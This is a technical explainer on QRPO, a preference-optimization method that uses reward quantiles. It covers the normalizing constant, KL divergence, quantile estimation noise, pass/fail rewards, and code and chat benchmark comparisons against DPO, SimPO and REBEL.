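A response that scores at least as high as 90% of reference responses gets a reward of 0.9. If ties never happen, quantiles of reference responses are uniform between 0 and 1, because exactly 30% of responses fall in the lowest 30%, and likewise for every other percentage. Z depends only on the distribution of rewards, so

Z = ∫₀¹ e^{u/β} du = β(e^{1/β} − 1).

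This value is the same for every prompt, reference policy and reward model. At β = 0.1 it is about 2,202, which makes β log Z about 0.77. At such values of β the −1 is negligible, and the QRPO loss becomes

(u − 1 − β log β − βh_θ)².

The same formula can be used to check the constant that SPPO sets to 0.5. If the preference model ranks responses strictly and always prefers the higher-ranked one, a response's win rate against the policy is its quantile, and the constant is 0.54 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 0.1.

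### What the transformation changes

The constant is known because QRPO optimises a different objective, which uses reward quantiles instead of the rewards themselves. Quantiles preserve the order of responses to a prompt but discard the distances between their rewards. If the reference policy gives only poor answers to one prompt and only excellent answers to another, QRPO tilts it equally on both.

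The same β also tilts π_ref much less when the reward is a quantile. The ratio π*/π_ref is at most e^{1/β}/Z, or about 1/β, so at β = 0.1 the best response becomes about ten times as likely. The divergence KL(π*‖π_ref) is about log(1/β) − 1, which is 1.3 nats at this β, compared with 50 nats for a normally distributed reward with unit variance. Reaching 50 nats with quantiles would require a β of about 10^−22.

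For small β, Matrenok and colleagues interpret the QRPO policy as approximating best-of-n sampling with n = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1 this is best-of-11, whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 1.49 nats. QRPO therefore avoids the huge sample sizes of the Gaussian example partly by choosing a target that a small batch of reference responses can approximate.

A further transformation f(u) can change the shape of the reward while keeping the constant a one-dimensional integral, Z = ∫₀¹ e^{f(u)/β} du. Setting f(u) = log u gives Z = β/(β + 1) and, when 1/β is a whole number, the exact match with best-of-n described earlier. The inverse of the normal distribution function makes the reward Gaussian again, with a known Z = e^{1/(2β²)}. But it is fragile with sampled quantiles, because any response that scores higher than the whole reference batch has an estimated quantile of 1 and so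 an infinite transformed reward.

Training in rounds can also move the policy further from the reference. With a fixed reward, the exponents add up over rounds, as in REBEL. Recomputing quantiles against the new policy in each round has a stronger effect. Two rounds at β = 0.1 can make the best response about 100 times as likely, while one round at β = 0.05 makes it 20 times as likely.

### Estimating quantiles

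QRPO still needs reference samples. It draws n responses per prompt before training and estimates u as the share that score no higher than the training response. Unlike log Ẑ, this estimate is unbiased, and its standard deviation is √(u(1 − u)/n). For u = 0.9 and n = 10, the standard deviation is 0.095. An error of that size shifts the target log-ratio by about 0.95 nats at β = 0.1 and 9.5 nats at β = 0.01.

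Code that reuses a reference response for training should leave that response out of its own quantile estimate. With n = 3 reference responses, including the response raises the expected estimate for a median response from 0.50 to 0.67.

Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. Using more helped when the training responses also came from the reference model. When a stronger model wrote the training responses, one or three reference responses were enough, because most of its responses scored near or above the top of the reference distribution.

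With a single reference reward, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training response scored at least as high as one random reference response and 0 otherwise, so it is close to a preference label. QRPO's chat results on the Magpie-Air dataset used this setting, so they do not depend on precise quantiles.

A response's probability should fall during training if its quantile is below the break-even value, β log Z. At β = 0.1, only the top 23% of reference responses should become more likely, and at β = 0.01 only the top 5%. In one preference dataset, the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. As the formula predicts, training at β = 0.1 raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones, while at β = 0.01 and below both probabilities fell.

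The best chat results came from β = 0.0003, where even a median response has a target of about −1,660 nats. No useful model would meet such a target, so these results depend on how training generalises before the model gets close to it. Matrenok and colleagues observed rapid improvement followed by sharp degradation at small β. They consider this regime unsuitable for training a general-purpose model on many tasks.

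### Ties and pass/fail rewards

The uniform distribution requires rewards that are continuous, or nearly so. With 0/1 rewards, every correct answer has quantile 1 and every wrong answer has quantile 1 − p, which gives

Z = (1 − p)e^{(1−p)/β} + p·e^{1/β}.

The constant again depends on the pass rate, which must be estimated from samples. For p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.916. Using the continuous value of 0.770 would give correct answers a target of +2.3 nats and wrong answers +1.3, so training would push up the probability of every response.

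Even with the correct constant, the quantile transformation suits pass/fail rewards badly, because it shrinks the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers from 1 to the pass rate p. Tilting by quantiles multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^{p/β}, so the tilt is weakest on hard prompts, where improvement matters most. At β = 0.1, the factor is 2.7 at a pass rate of 10% and about 8,100 at 90%.

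Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of each reward value when the reward can take fewer than about ten values, and using the continuous formula otherwise. They derive the discrete version for completeness and leave its noise as an open question.

### QRPO on code and chat

For programming, Matrenok and colleagues used LeetCode problems, with the share of test cases passed as the reward. They treated this reward as continuous, although many programs can tie, for example by failing every test. All methods started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Tülu 3 supervised fine-tuning. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length.

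| Method | Average test cases passed, % |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9 ± 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 18.8 ± 1.1 |
| SimPO | 22.3 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 26.1 ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 30.2 ± 1.4 |
| QRPO | 32.7 ± 1.0 |

QRPO scores 2.5 points higher than DPO, and their error ranges nearly overlap. Matrenok and colleagues attribute the lead to learning from absolute rewards instead of preferences. The REBEL result complicates this explanation, because REBEL uses the size of reward differences and still did worse than DPO, which uses only their sign.

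For chat, they trained 225 models per method and chose among them using separate validation data. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
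| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO clearly outperforms the alternatives with Llama but only matches the best of them with Mistral. Without the length correction, it scores below DPO in both Mistral settings (46.6 against 49.8, and 36.7 against 39.0).

Matrenok and colleagues also report less length bias with QRPO. For the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, the rewards implied by the DPO and SimPO policies rose with response length, while those implied by QRPO and REBEL did not. The reward model was trained to resist length bias, and they suggest that a policy inherits this resistance only when its training method uses the reward scores directly. The evidence is less clear for the Llama model trained on UltraFeedback. Correcting for length lowered QRPO's win rate from 65.6% to 49.8%, which usually means that its answers were longer, but raised the scores of DPO,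 SimPO and REBEL.
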